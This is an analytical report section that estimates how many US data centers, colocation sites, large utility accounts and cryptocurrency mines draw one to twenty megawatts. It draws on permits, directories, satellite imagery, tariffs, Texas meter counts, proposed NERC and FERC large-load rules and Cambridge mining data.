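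Equinix's own total can serve as a small second list. Permits cover 71% of Equinix's data centers. If they cover the same share of all data centers, the 1,416 sites on Business Insider's map imply that about 2,000 were built or approved by the end of 2025. Because the comparison includes only 79 sites, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 1,750 to 2,300. The estimate probably undercounts the sites of small operators, whose generators are easier to overlook, and overcounts those of companies like Amazon that own their buildings and hold their own permits. If half to two-thirds of the 2,000 draw one to twenty megawatts, there are roughly 1,000 to 1,300 data centers of that size.

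A second list would help most for company-run data centers. The federal ENERGY STAR program lists 314 certified data centers, including some that belong to the insurer Humana. The program gives each site's state but withholds its address for security reasons, so an analyst would have to match sites by owner and floor space.

### How many US colocation sites there are

PeeringDB's 1,380 entries are the natural starting point because its definition of a facility closely matches that of a colocation site. The true number of colocation sites is probably higher, because registration is voluntary and a site that rents whole halls to one or two customers has less need to attract networks.

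Data Center Map gives a higher figure of about 2,500. This is Pew's count of 3,068 sites from that directory, minus the 563 operating sites that Baxtel lists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the remaining sites are colocation and smaller cloud sites, and some are enterprise data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The remainder is probably larger than 2,500, because Data Center Map covers hyperscale operators selectively and probably lacks some of the 563.

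The permit records suggest a count near the lower end of the range. *American Data Centers* lists 1,240 sites, 300 of which belong to the same four companies. If the other 940 are 71% of the sites outside those companies, there are about 1,300 such sites. These include data centers that owners such as Mastercard, Vanguard and Stanford University run for their own use.

The United States probably has between 1,400 and 2,500 colocation facilities. The number of separate grid connections is likely closer to 1,400, because Data Center Map can count several rooms in one building as separate facilities. If the share of facilities that draw 1 to 20 MW on average is the same as in the European register, 600 to 1,200 of them are in that range. That share is provisional, because the register mixes colocation with other kinds of data center.

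### Looking from above

Satellite images can show a data center even if it is missing from directories and its owner uses a shell company to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centers in these images. So far, people have mostly used the images to check sites they already knew about. Epoch AI, for example, finds candidates in published images and documents, then uses satellite images to follow construction.

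They also concentrate on the largest data centers. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers have a combined capacity of 19.6 GW, an average of about 200 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that an earlier version of the catalog accounted for 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That share isn't necessarily the limit of what images can reveal, because Epoch AI looked only for big sites.

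Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) tested how well software can recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software identified every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the two smallest was a university cluster. They don't say how many larger sites were tested, and they caution that their detection limit of about 10 MW depends on this one analysis.

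Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The success above 10 MW is hard to judge without the sample size. If there were ten sites, a classifier that finds 80% of such sites would still find all ten about one time in nine.

The test is also less relevant to the band than it seems. The sizes given are capacities, and at 58% use the three smallest sites would average less than 1 MW. The 3.2 MW site would average about 1.9 MW, which is in the band. Some of the sites that Clymer's classifier found may well be in the band too, because a data center with 10 to 34 MW of capacity averages roughly 6 to 20 MW. The sample had no sites with capacities between 3.2 and 10 MW, the range where the classifier presumably starts to find them.

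AI sites should become easier to recognize by their cooling equipment somewhere between 1 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10 MW AI site sheds its heat through big water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are only economic above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and that much cooling looks odd on such a small building. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and offices.

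They add that 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But most buildings with towers are in the smaller group, because EIA counted only about 49,000 larger buildings and nearly 5.9 million smaller ones. That works out to some 21,000 larger buildings with a tower and about 176,000 smaller ones. An analyst would therefore have to judge the size of the cooling equipment as well as its presence.

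False alarms are the main obstacle to a national count from images. A classifier that mistook one commercial building in a thousand for a data center would produce about 5,900 false alarms, nearly twice the number of data centers in Pew's count. Someone would have to check each one against a permit, a directory or an electricity bill.

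## Utility customer classes and meter records

Utility billing records are the closest thing to a census of large sites. Utilities meter and bill nearly every connection, except street lights and a few other small loads. Their records cover the hospitals, factories and data centers in the one-to-twenty-megawatt band, as well as the mines, oil fields and waterworks that EIA's surveys leave out. A utility could count its accounts that use 8.76 to 175.2 GWh a year with a single database query.

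Few utilities publish a count of customers that draw one to twenty megawatts. Regulators mostly ask utilities for figures that help to set rates, and a large customer's electricity use can reveal how much it produces. *16 Tex. Admin. Code § 25.506* requires Texas's main grid operator to post aggregated data but forbids it to disclose "competitively sensitive consumption data". Outsiders can usually get only customer counts by sector or tariff and, in some places, counts of customers that must have a particular kind of meter.

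### Federal counts by sector

EIA collects customer numbers and sales from utilities of every size. Its *2023 Utility Bundled Retail Sales* includes utilities as small as one in Akiachak, Alaska, with 251 customers. A "customer" in these figures is an account. Each utility should report the average of its 12 month-end account totals, according to a copy of the federal form's instructions on OMB.report.

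National electricity sales limit how many large sites there can be. EIA's *Table 2.5. Sales of Electricity to Ultimate Customers* lists 2022 sales of 1,391 TWh to commercial customers, 1,020 TWh to industrial customers and 7 TWh to transportation. Together, that is enough electricity for about 276,000 sites averaging 1 MW.

Sales data also help estimate how much electricity use the surveys miss. Factories bought 807 TWh in 2022, according to EIA's manufacturing survey, 213 TWh less than utilities sold to industrial customers. Commercial buildings used 1,196 TWh in 2018, 186 TWh less than commercial sales that year. Together, the two gaps could supply at most 46,000 sites of 1 MW. The number of such sites missed by the surveys must be far smaller, because the gaps also include farms, street lights and many small accounts.

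The gaps are hard to interpret because utilities define "industrial" differently. EIA warns that some classify customers by industry code and others by the size of their demand or use. A large data center is a service business by industry code, but a utility that classifies by size may count it as industrial. EIA also says that utilities sometimes change their definitions, so the number of industrial customers can rise sharply even if no new factories open.

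Two neighboring utilities in Illinois show how little the label can mean. Naperville, a suburb of Chicago, has a municipal utility, while Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) serves Chicago and much of northern Illinois. Their federal returns for 2013 include these figures:

| Utility and sector | Accounts | Sales (MWh) | Average load per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naperville, commercial | 6,108 | 600,942 | 11 kW |
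| Naperville, industrial | 10 | 234,630 | 2.7 MW |
| ComEd, commercial | 149,508 | 7,883,890 | 6 kW |
| ComEd, industrial | 125 | 862,997 | 0.79 MW |

The 125 industrial customers listed for ComEd are only those that bought their energy from ComEd itself, so the full number is higher. Illinois lets customers choose another supplier, and ComEd reports those who do on a separate line because it only delivers their power. Anyone who uses only the first line will miss many of the largest accounts.

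Naperville's industrial class is closer to what a count needs, since its ten accounts average 2.7 MW. The city had 0.036% of the country's commercial and industrial sales that year, and scaling up gives

10 ÷ 0.00036 ≈ 28,000

large accounts nationwide. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from 13,000 to 51,000, because ten is such a small sample. Some of the ten may also average less than 1 MW, and a big hospital could be among the 6,108 commercial accounts. One suburb can't settle the national count, but the method works for any utility, and a few dozen well-chosen ones would shrink the sampling error considerably.

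### Customers by tariff

Tariffs divide customers more finely than sectors do. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires major utilities to file an annual report called Form 1 and doesn't treat it as confidential. Page 304 of the form lists electricity sales by rate schedule, the document that sets the price for a class of customers.

Catalyst Cooperative publishes this page as a dataset. Each row gives the energy sold, revenue, average number of customers and kilowatt-hours per customer. In an afternoon, an analyst could select every schedule whose customers average between 1 and 20 MW and add up their customer counts.

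The result would have errors in both directions, because a schedule that averages 3 MW can include many customers below 1 MW, and one that averages 0.2 MW can include some above 1 MW. Catalyst Cooperative notes that utilities describe their schedules in free text with no standard names, so somebody would have to look up the size limits in many of the tariffs.

Form 1 also leaves out most municipal utilities and cooperatives, which don't file it, and its sales page can omit customers who buy their energy from another supplier. The form should therefore be most useful in states where big investor-owned utilities still sell power to nearly everyone.

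### A tariff that runs from 1 to 20 MW

Idaho is one of those states, and Idaho Power's large-power tariff, Schedule 19, almost matches the band. The copy of the tariff on OpenEI, a public energy database, bills customers for their demand during the busiest 15 minutes of each billing period, with a minimum of 1,000 kW. Daily Energy Insider's *Idaho Power seeking approval for large-load special contract* reports that customers that want more than 20 MW need a special contract, which the state's utility commission must approve.

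Both limits refer to peak demand, so the class is shifted relative to the band. How far depends on the load factor. The table below assumes that customer numbers fall with size along a Pareto curve, like the one used above for commercial buildings, with *a* between 1.4 and 1.83. If *L* is the load factor, the share of a 1–20 MW tariff class that averages at least 1 MW is

share = (*L*^*a* − 20^−*a*) ÷ (1 − 20^−*a*)

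| Load factor | Peak of a site that averages 1 MW | Peak of a site that averages 20 MW | Share of the tariff class in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 MW | 40 MW | 28–37% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 MW | 29 MW | 52–60% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 MW | 22 MW | 82–86% |

Even a tariff with limits of exactly 1 and 20 MW can overstate the count by a factor of two or three. Most of the error is near the lower limit, because many customers have a peak just above 1 MW but an average below it. The tariff also misses a few large sites whose peaks are above 20 MW but whose averages are below it.

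Idaho Power (2025) forecast that the seven "over 20 MW" customers it serves under special contracts would use 1,442 GWh in the year from June 2025, or 9% of its sales in Idaho. That averages 206 GWh each, or a load of 23.5 MW. If one customer averaged 60 MW, the other six would average about 17 MW, so it's quite possible that most of the seven are in the 1 to 20 MW band.

The contracts also allow a rough estimate of the number of US sites above the tariff limit. Idaho Power's 15.57 TWh is about 0.4% of US electricity sales, including sales to homes. Scaling up the seven contracts by that share gives about 1,800 customers with peaks above 20 MW, with a range of 700 to 3,600 from chance alone. That range is too narrow because Idaho's mix of customers differs from the country's. The number of Schedule 19 customers would be a better basis for scaling because a larger group has less random error.

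### Texas sites with compulsory interval meters

Texas has a direct count of large customers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state, and its rules have required an interval meter at any premises with a peak above 700 kW or a connection above 60 kilovolts. Moorty explains in *Co-Located Load Generation in ERCOT* that customers with peaks above 700 kW also pay transmission charges based on their share of demand when the whole grid peaks.

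ERCOT's *PWG Meeting Notes* (2020) give the number of customers with the corresponding billing profile on February 4, 2020:

| Utility | Customers with the interval-meter profile |
|---|---|
| Oncor | 7,058 |
| CenterPoint | 4,611 |
| AEP Texas | 1,104 |
| Texas-New Mexico Power | 352 |
| Total | 13,125 |

The profile is an imperfect test of size. Utilities let some customers keep it after their demand fell below 700 kW, and some customers above that threshold can choose another profile. CenterPoint sets its threshold in kilovolt-amperes, so it is slightly lower in kilowatts for many sites.

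The larger omission from the 13,125 figure is the large sites served by cities and cooperatives that don't let customers choose their electricity supplier. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) puts the total demand of these utilities' customers at 23,954 MW in February 2025 but doesn't divide it by customer type. Much of that demand must come from homes.

A higher meter threshold would have suited this count better. ERCOT's *Increase the Interval Data Recorder Meter Mandatory Install Requirement* (2015) proposed raising the threshold from 700 kW to 1.5 MW, which is the peak of a site that averages 1 MW at a load factor of two-thirds. Its backers withdrew it. A later proposal, ERCOT (2020), kept the 700 kW threshold but added a second profile for large customers with ordinary smart meters and ended ERCOT's report on who needs an interval meter. Anyone repeating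 the count would have to check for both profiles.

Most of the 13,125 customers probably average well below 1 MW. A site with a peak of 700 kW and a load factor of 0.5 averages only 350 kW. The same two Pareto curves give an estimate of how many reach 1 MW, along with the electricity that all 13,125 would use:

| Load factor | *a* = 1.83: customers averaging 1 MW or more | All 13,125 together | *a* = 1.4: customers averaging 1 MW or more | All 13,125 together |
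|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 89 TWh | 3,000 | 141 TWh |
| 0.7 | 3,600 | 124 TWh | 4,800 | 197 TWh |
| 0.9 | 5,600 | 160 TWh | 6,900 | 254 TWh |

The electricity totals make some of these combinations very unlikely. The four utilities' territories include Dallas and Houston, and a reasonable guess is that they account for 7% to 9% of the country's non-residential sales. That would be 158 to 203 TWh in 2020, including the electricity used by every shop, school and small office. The 13,125 large customers can't have used nearly all of it, so the entries of 160 TWh and above are very unlikely. The most plausible range is about 1,900 to 3,600 customers, few of which would average more than 20 MW.

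Dividing by the same 7% to 9% gives roughly 21,000 to 51,000 accounts nationwide. The load factor accounts for more of that range than the guess about market share does. Scaling from Texas could also easily give too many large sites, because Texas isn't typical. Butler lists 6,800 MW of observed load there from oil and gas and 6,200 MW from other large industry.

Still, the Texas and Naperville ranges overlap, and both are compatible with the 18,000 to 27,000 commercial buildings and factories estimated from EIA's surveys. This agreement mildly supports a national total in the tens of thousands, but it doesn't show whether the total is nearer 20,000 or 40,000.

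### Consumption bands in Europe

European statistics sort business customers by annual use, which avoids the problem of peak demand. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes electricity prices in seven bands. The top four matter here:

| Annual use (MWh) | Average load | Customers needed to use 1 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000–20,000 | 0.23–2.3 MW | 50–500 |
| 20,000–70,000 | 2.3–8.0 MW | 14–50 |
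| 70,000–150,000 | 8.0–17.1 MW | 7–14 |
| Above 150,000 | above 17.1 MW | fewer than 7 |

The middle two bands fall entirely within 1 to 20 MW. Eurostat publishes how much electricity each band uses, which can be converted into a number of customers using the last column. Suppose businesses in a country buy 100 TWh a year, a fifth of it in the 20,000–70,000 MWh band. That band then has between about 290 and 1,000 customers.

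Eurostat's bands are least helpful for the sizes where most of the sites fall. In the estimate for American factories, nearly half of those in the 1–20 MW range averaged less than 2 MW. European factories of that size would fall in the same band as sites that average as little as 0.23 MW. An analyst would have to assume how sizes are distributed within that band, as with EIA's top class of commercial buildings.

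The British government uses the same size bands for business electricity prices, so its figures have the same weakness. Britain has long required half-hourly meters at sites with peak demand above 100 kW. Germany requires meters that record load over time for customers using more than 100,000 kWh a year, which is an average of only 11 kW. Both groups are far too broad to count megawatt-scale sites. Probably no more than 1–2% of the German customers average 1 MW or more.

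### Split accounts, on-site generation and privacy

A count of accounts can miss a whole university and include one large data-center campus twice, as in the invented examples at the start. Grouping accounts by service address would fix many of these errors, but it would work less well for a campus that spans several streets or a building whose tenants have their own accounts.

On-site generation, common at pulp mills, matters more to an inspector than to a count of grid loads, because an AI cluster with its own gas turbines could look like a much smaller customer. The timing of grid use also matters. Moorty notes that a site with a generator counts toward the Texas transmission charge only if it was drawing from the grid when the system peaked.

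Privacy rules are most restrictive for small groups. California and Illinois have used a "15/15" rule, which allows the release of aggregated data only if the group has at least 15 customers and none uses more than 15% of the total. Naperville's ten industrial accounts and Idaho's seven special contracts would both be too few. A small utility might have only a handful of customers in the one-to-twenty-megawatt band, and one factory could easily use more than 15% of the group's electricity.

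These rules mainly protect figures on energy use. A count of accounts reveals much less, and regulators already make a good deal public in rate cases. For example, Idaho Power (2024) withheld parts of one witness's testimony as trade secrets but publicly filed a comparison of revenue by rate schedule. A state commission could ask each utility how many accounts draw one to twenty megawatts without asking for customers' names or exact usage.

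### How many large loads run flat

An inspector searching utility records for AI clusters would look for loads that are both high and steady. If most sites drawing one to twenty megawatts averaged half their peak load (a load factor of 0.5), looking for steady loads would leave far fewer sites to check.

Published load factors usually describe a whole class of customers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 83* requires utilities to report load factors by customer class when they ask for new rates, and to explain how they divide their research sample by size. ComEd (2024) uses smart-meter data to build hourly load profiles for each delivery class.

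A customer class can have a much steadier load than its members. For example, two sites might each draw 2 MW for 12 hours a day and nothing otherwise, one by day and the other by night. Each has a load factor of 0.5, but together they draw a steady 2 MW, which is a load factor of 1. Real classes are less extreme, but different peak times always raise the combined load factor. An average also hides the variation among sites, since an average load factor of 0.7 could mean that every site is at 0.7 or that half are at 0.9 and half at 0.5.

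ERCOT sorts individual business customers by load factor. The 2020 meeting notes refer to high, medium and low profiles, and a draft rule attached to the notes calculates load factor from average hourly use and maximum demand over 12 months. But the sorting is meant for customers below 700 kW. ERCOT has actual readings for larger customers, so it doesn't need to assume a typical pattern for them.

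A utility could answer the question directly from those readings by selecting accounts that average 1 to 20 MW and counting how many have an annual load factor above, say, 0.8. Without that count, the known types of site give only a rough idea. Continuous processes such as chemical and paper production should have nearly flat loads. The estimate from EIA's factory survey puts about 3,000 chemical plants in the band, so flat loads probably number at least in the thousands.

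### The federal 20 MW line

In early 2026, it seemed that federal rules might soon identify large computing sites just above the 1–20 MW band. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy had proposed national rules for connecting large loads, which FERC describes as generally those above 20 MW. On April 1, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, proposed requiring data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 20 MW or more to register, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026).

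Both thresholds have since changed. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (June 2026) suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak of at least 50 MW. NERC raised its own threshold to 50 MW in August (Brinckman, *NERC Computational Load Standards*, 2026).

| Rule or proposal | Size | Connection voltage | Sites covered |
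|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Secretary, October 2025 | above 20 MW | transmission grid | all kinds |
| NERC, April 2026 | at least 20 MW | at least 60 kV | computing |
| FERC, June 2026 | at least 50 MW | above 69 kV | new customers of all kinds |
| NERC, August 2026 | at least 50 MW | at least 100 kV | computing |
| Texas, since 2025 | at least 75 MW | no minimum | all kinds |

NERC's version is close to taking effect. In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year and to develop registration criteria. The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Under Brinckman's August schedule, FERC would approve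 the rules in the first quarter of 2027.

The resulting register will list the companies that own or operate large computing sites. Using NERC's own data and a commercial dataset, Brinckman puts data center load at 79,502 MW by the end of 2027, including sites not yet running, of which the 50 MW threshold would capture 68,228 MW, or 86%. Every registered site must have at least 50 MW, so there can be at most about 1,360 of them.

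The other 11,274 MW is in sites that are too small or connect at too low a voltage to be registered. The estimate from permit records was roughly 1,000 to 1,300 US data centers in the band, and dividing the unregistered load among that many gives 9 to 11 MW each. That is plausible but a little high for sites that average 1 to 20 MW, which is expected because the unregistered load also includes sites between 20 and 50 MW. The comparison can't confirm the count, but it shows that the register could cover most of the power while leaving out about half of the sites.

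A few registered sites may still fall in the band, because NERC's threshold applies to connected load rather than actual draw. Butler reports that data centers in the competitive part of Texas had approval for 2,805 MW but never drew more than 1,397 MW at once. A site with 50 MW of connected load that peaked at half that load and had a load factor of 0.8 would average 20 MW.

FERC's own proceeding is even less likely to produce a list of existing sites, because it concerns new customers. The June orders don't impose a single national tariff, according to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), and five regional grid operators have filed separate plans, which Patel describes in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). Another proposal, from the Midwestern operator MISO, also starts at 50 MW, and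 its rules for computing apply only to large loads with at least 25 MW of computing equipment, according to Howland's *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (2026).

Some regional rules may apply to smaller loads. Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers* gives regional thresholds of 10 to 75 MW, though an anonymous blog is a weak source for this. A 10 MW threshold would cover some new sites in the 10 to 20 MW range. Hospitals, factories and older data centers of that size that are already connected would still appear only in their utilities' billing records.

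## Cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency mine is a building or a row of shipping containers full of identical machines that run day and night. Mines are harder to tell apart from AI clusters by their electricity bills than hospitals or most factories are. Most mines produce bitcoin, which their machines win by guessing answers to numerical puzzles. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and for all the world's bitcoin miners together it is about 10^21, or 1,000 exahashes (EH) per second.

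Anyone can estimate the world's hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, but few governments make miners report where their machines are. Researchers therefore know much more about mining's total electricity use than about the number of mines.

### EIA's list of 137 mines

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) is based on the most thorough public list of American mines. The agency searched trade publications, company accounts, news articles and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. It found 137 mines and determined the maximum power use of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW.

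That is about 102 MW of capacity per mine, five times the 20 MW upper limit. EIA assumes, based on what a few operators told it, that mines run at about 80% of capacity. At that rate, the average mine with a known capacity would draw 81 MW, and mines that draw 1 to 20 MW would have capacities of 1.25 to 25 MW.

Machine counts also suggest that sites are large. EIA reports that individual mines can have 10,000 to 20,000 machines and that the largest have as many as 100,000. Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) lists one recent model at 3,276 watts. With 10% added for cooling, 10,000 of these machines draw 36 MW. A mine drawing 1 to 20 MW would have only about 280 to 5,500 of them.

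EIA's sources would tend to miss small mines. Publicly traded companies publish accounts, and reporters and members of Congress take more interest in a 250 MW mine than in a 5 MW one. The 36 mines with no capacity figure are probably smaller than the rest. EIA's map shows only the 52 sites for which the agency had both a location and a capacity, and the accompanying text doesn't include a count of those below 20 MW.

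EIA's *Supporting Statement*, a planning document for a later survey, offers better evidence. It lists 82 mining companies with about 150 sites and estimates that the 25 largest companies have about 95% of the capacity EIA could identify, which leaves about 5% for the other 57. If the total was close to 10,275 MW, those 57 companies had about 514 MW, or 9 MW each on average. At 80% use, a company with one site would draw about 7 MW on average, well within the 1–20 MW band.

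So EIA's list could include several dozen mines that draw one to twenty megawatts, even though its average mine draws far more. This count is rough because EIA knew the capacity of most companies but not all. The 5% may belong to fewer than 57 companies, in which case their mines would be larger.

### Working down from the world total

EIA's second method starts with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimate of the world's electricity use for bitcoin mining. The Centre assumes that miners run only machines that earn more than their electricity costs, and calculates how much power a typical mix of these machines would need to produce the world's hashrate. Its low estimate assumes efficient machines, and its high estimate assumes the least efficient ones that are still profitable.

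For 2023 this gave 67 to 240 TWh, with a best guess of 120 TWh. EIA assumed that 38% of mining was in the United States:

0.38 × 67 to 240 TWh = 25 to 91 TWh a year, or 2.9 to 10.4 GW on average

The best guess of 120 TWh implies an average draw of about 5.2 GW for the United States. But the 101 mines with known capacities would alone average 8.2 GW if they ran at 80% of capacity. Either American mining used much more electricity than the best guess, those mines ran far below 80%, or some of the listed capacity did not exist yet.

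Subtracting the listed mines from the national total doesn't give a usable estimate for small mines, because the remainder is anywhere from −5.3 GW to 2.2 GW. The top of that range sets a loose upper limit on their number. It is enough for about 270 mines averaging 8 MW, but it would also have to cover the 36 listed mines of unknown capacity. A later Department of Energy estimate for 2024, which the Congressional Research Service puts at about 25 to 100 TWh, is no narrower.

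### The survey that a lawsuit stopped

EIA planned to replace these estimates with a compulsory monthly survey of every mine it knew about, running from February to July 2024. It asked for emergency approval to skip the usual public comment period, and the White House budget office granted it within days.

Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) reports that EIA had justified the hurry by arguing that a rising bitcoin price could encourage more mining during a cold snap, when electricity demand was already high. On February 22 the mining company Riot Platforms and a trade association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued, arguing that miners help the grid in a cold snap because they are among the first customers to switch off.

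A court temporarily blocked the survey the next day. In a settlement on March 1, EIA agreed to destroy any answers it had received and to follow the normal comment procedure if it tried again. Utility Dive reported that the agency was preparing to propose a new version, but the Congressional Research Service found in April 2026 that EIA had made no further attempt to collect data on mining.

The survey would have replaced the assumed 80% with each site's actual electricity use. EIA could then have counted the known mines that draw one to twenty megawatts, but not mines missing from its list. The *Supporting Statement* says that EIA had no estimate of how much American mining the list covered, so the agency ruled out using the answers to estimate a national total.

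The survey could also have missed small mines without lowering its response rate much. EIA expected answers from companies with more than 90% of the listed capacity, and it would have met that target even if all 57 of the smaller companies had ignored the survey.

### How the Cambridge map works

EIA's figure of 38% comes from Cambridge's map of bitcoin mining. Most miners join a mining pool, a service that combines the hashrate of many miners and splits the rewards among them. Their machines connect to the pool, so it can see their IP addresses, which usually indicate a country. Cambridge says that a few pools add up their hashrate by country and send it the totals without the addresses. Cambridge combines these totals and assumes that the rest of the world's hashrate has the same distribution.

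Suppose one pool has 200 EH/s, half of it from the United States, and another has 100 EH/s, a fifth of it from the United States. Together they have 120 EH/s from the United States out of 300 EH/s, or 40%. If the world total is 900 EH/s, the map places 360 EH/s in the United States, though the pools' data cover only 120 EH/s there.

The participating pools never had more than about 38% of the world's hashrate, and they had 33% in the last period. Cambridge Judge Business School gives the American share for that period as 37.84%. The true share could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the other pools' miners were American, to 79%, if all of them were. The error is unlikely to be that large, because the participating pools served customers around the world. But most of these pools were once headquartered in China, and their customers may not have been typical.

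Miners can also hide their location by routing their connection through another country. After China banned mining in June 2021, its reported share of the world's hashrate fell to practically zero in July and August, then jumped to more than 20% in September. Cambridge doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month, which suggests that many never stopped mining and only disguised their locations. Germany and Ireland had persistently high shares on Cambridge's map, even though Cambridge knows of no significant mining in either country.

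Cambridge argues that such disguises usually matter less. An indirect connection slows miners slightly, which loses them some of their rewards, so most have no reason to use one unless they fear the authorities. This argument is reasonable for Texas but not for China, where mining is illegal.

The map's data end in January 2022, so EIA multiplied a world total for 2023 by a share from the start of the previous year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) itself describes the map as outdated.

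A map based on mining pool data would not show how many mines there are, even if it were current and complete. Seven gigawatts of American mining could come from 70 sites of 100 MW or 7,000 sites of 1 MW, and the pools would report the same share for the country. Cambridge considered keeping a list of individual mines but decided against it because such a list takes constant work, is prone to errors and could expose the operators.

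### Newer figures on where mining happens

Cambridge surveyed mining companies in mid-2024. Ninety-seven companies registered and 49 completed the survey. Those 49 had 7.3 GW of capacity, an average of about 149 MW each, and 48% of the world's hashrate, so the survey provides very little information about small operators. The United States accounted for 75.4% of the respondents' activity, but Cambridge warns that American companies were much more willing to take part.

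If 75.4% of the survey respondents' hashrate was American, their American mines alone had about 36% of the world's hashrate. Cambridge cites another estimate of 36% for the whole country. Both figures can be right only if the respondents did practically all American mining, which is hard to believe when half of the registered companies didn't finish the survey. The true American share in 2024 was probably higher than 36%, unless American machines were less efficient than those elsewhere.

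If the United States had 45% of world mining, the companies that didn't answer would have had about 9% of world mining there, or roughly 1.3 GW. If all of that had been in mines averaging 8 MW, there would have been about 170 of them.

*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the latest national shares. Its publisher, Luxor, runs a mining pool and trades mining machines. The middle columns of the table below show Philpot's figures. The last column converts them at about 21 joules per trillion guesses, the efficiency of one mining machine model that the Congressional Research Service lists for 2025.

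| Country | Share of world hashrate, mid-2026 | Hashrate (EH per second) | Approximate load (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.7% | 345 | 7.2 |
| Russia | 17.2% | 162 | 3.4 |
| China | 12.2% | 115 | 2.4 |
| Paraguay | 4.7% | 44 | 0.9 |
| Kazakhstan | about 1.6% | 15 | 0.3 |
| World | 100% | 940 | 20 |

The conversion looks about right for the world as a whole. Scaling up Cambridge's 2024 survey gives a global capacity of about 15 GW. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a 38% increase in preliminary results from a second Cambridge survey, which would bring the total to about 21 GW. The conversion is less reliable for single countries, because miners with very cheap electricity can afford to keep older machines running.

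These loads also change quickly. Philpot attributes a fall in hashrate in the first half of 2026 to a bitcoin price about 50% below its October 2025 peak, which made older machines unprofitable. By late October 2026, global hashrate had recovered to nearly 1,100 EH per second, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). If the United States kept its share of global hashrate, its mines were then drawing more than 8 GW.

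### From gigawatts to a number of mines

To convert a country's total mining load into a count of mines that draw one to twenty megawatts, we also need those mines' share of the total and their average load.

number of mines in the band = national load × share in band-sized mines ÷ average load of such a mine

For example, if the national load is 6 GW, mines drawing 1 to 20 MW account for 10% of it, and those mines average 8 MW each, there are 6,000 MW × 0.1 ÷ 8 MW = 75 of them. If their share is 30%, there are 225. The table shows how the count changes with each assumption.

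| National load | Share in band-sized mines | Mines, if they average 8 MW | Mines, if they average 4 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GW | 5% | 38 | 75 |
| 6 GW | 10% | 75 | 150 |
| 6 GW | 30% | 225 | 450 |
| 8 GW | 10% | 100 | 200 |
| 8 GW | 30% | 300 | 600 |

The national load is the best known of the three inputs. Nobody seems to have published the other two, the share and the average size. The share is probably at least about 5%, because the 57 smaller companies on EIA's list accounted for that much. The true figure should be higher, since big companies also own some small mines and EIA must have missed some small companies. An average of 8 MW is plausible given the 7 MW estimated for those 57 companies, but if small mines are much more common than medium-sized ones, as with factories, 4 MW would be closer.

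A range of 75 to 300 mines in the United States seems reasonable, though 500 would not be surprising. Both figures are small compared with the number of factories in the one-to-twenty-megawatt band, which is probably around 12,000. But because mines draw a steady load, they cause an inspector trouble disproportionate to their number.

A mine can also enter or leave the 1–20 MW range without any construction. A mine with 30 MW of capacity averages 24 MW at 80% use and 18 MW at 60%, so a fall in the bitcoin price could bring it into the range by reducing use. Operators also move their mines. EIA notes that they often stack machines in containers, which they can truck to wherever electricity is cheaper.

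Some mines use little or no grid power. EIA describes mines beside gas wells, where they burn gas that would otherwise be wasted, and mines that take power directly from an adjacent power plant. Such a mine might use 10 MW but have no grid load, so it would fall outside the band and the local utility would not see it.

### State records

No state seems to keep a public register of all its mines that draw one to twenty megawatts. New York has come closest. The Congressional Research Service describes a draft state report from 2025 on 11 mining operators that together use about 7.7 TWh a year and generate 1.6 TWh of it on site. They buy an average of about 63 MW each from the grid. These are again mostly large businesses, unless one or two of them use nearly all of the electricity.

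New York's utility tariffs may be more useful for counting small mines. Since 2018 the state has let municipal power authorities charge a special rate to customers that use a lot of electricity in a small space, such as mines. A utility that adopted the rate could count the accounts on it that average 1 to 20 MW. It would need to exclude any customers that aren't mines.

Texas has some of the largest mines in the country, but its grid operator's process for "large flexible loads" starts at 75 MW, far above the 1–20 MW range. The operator's list of connection requests is also a poor guide to existing mines, because in December 2025 mines accounted for about 20 GW of those requests, more than twice the likely load of all the mines then running in the United States.

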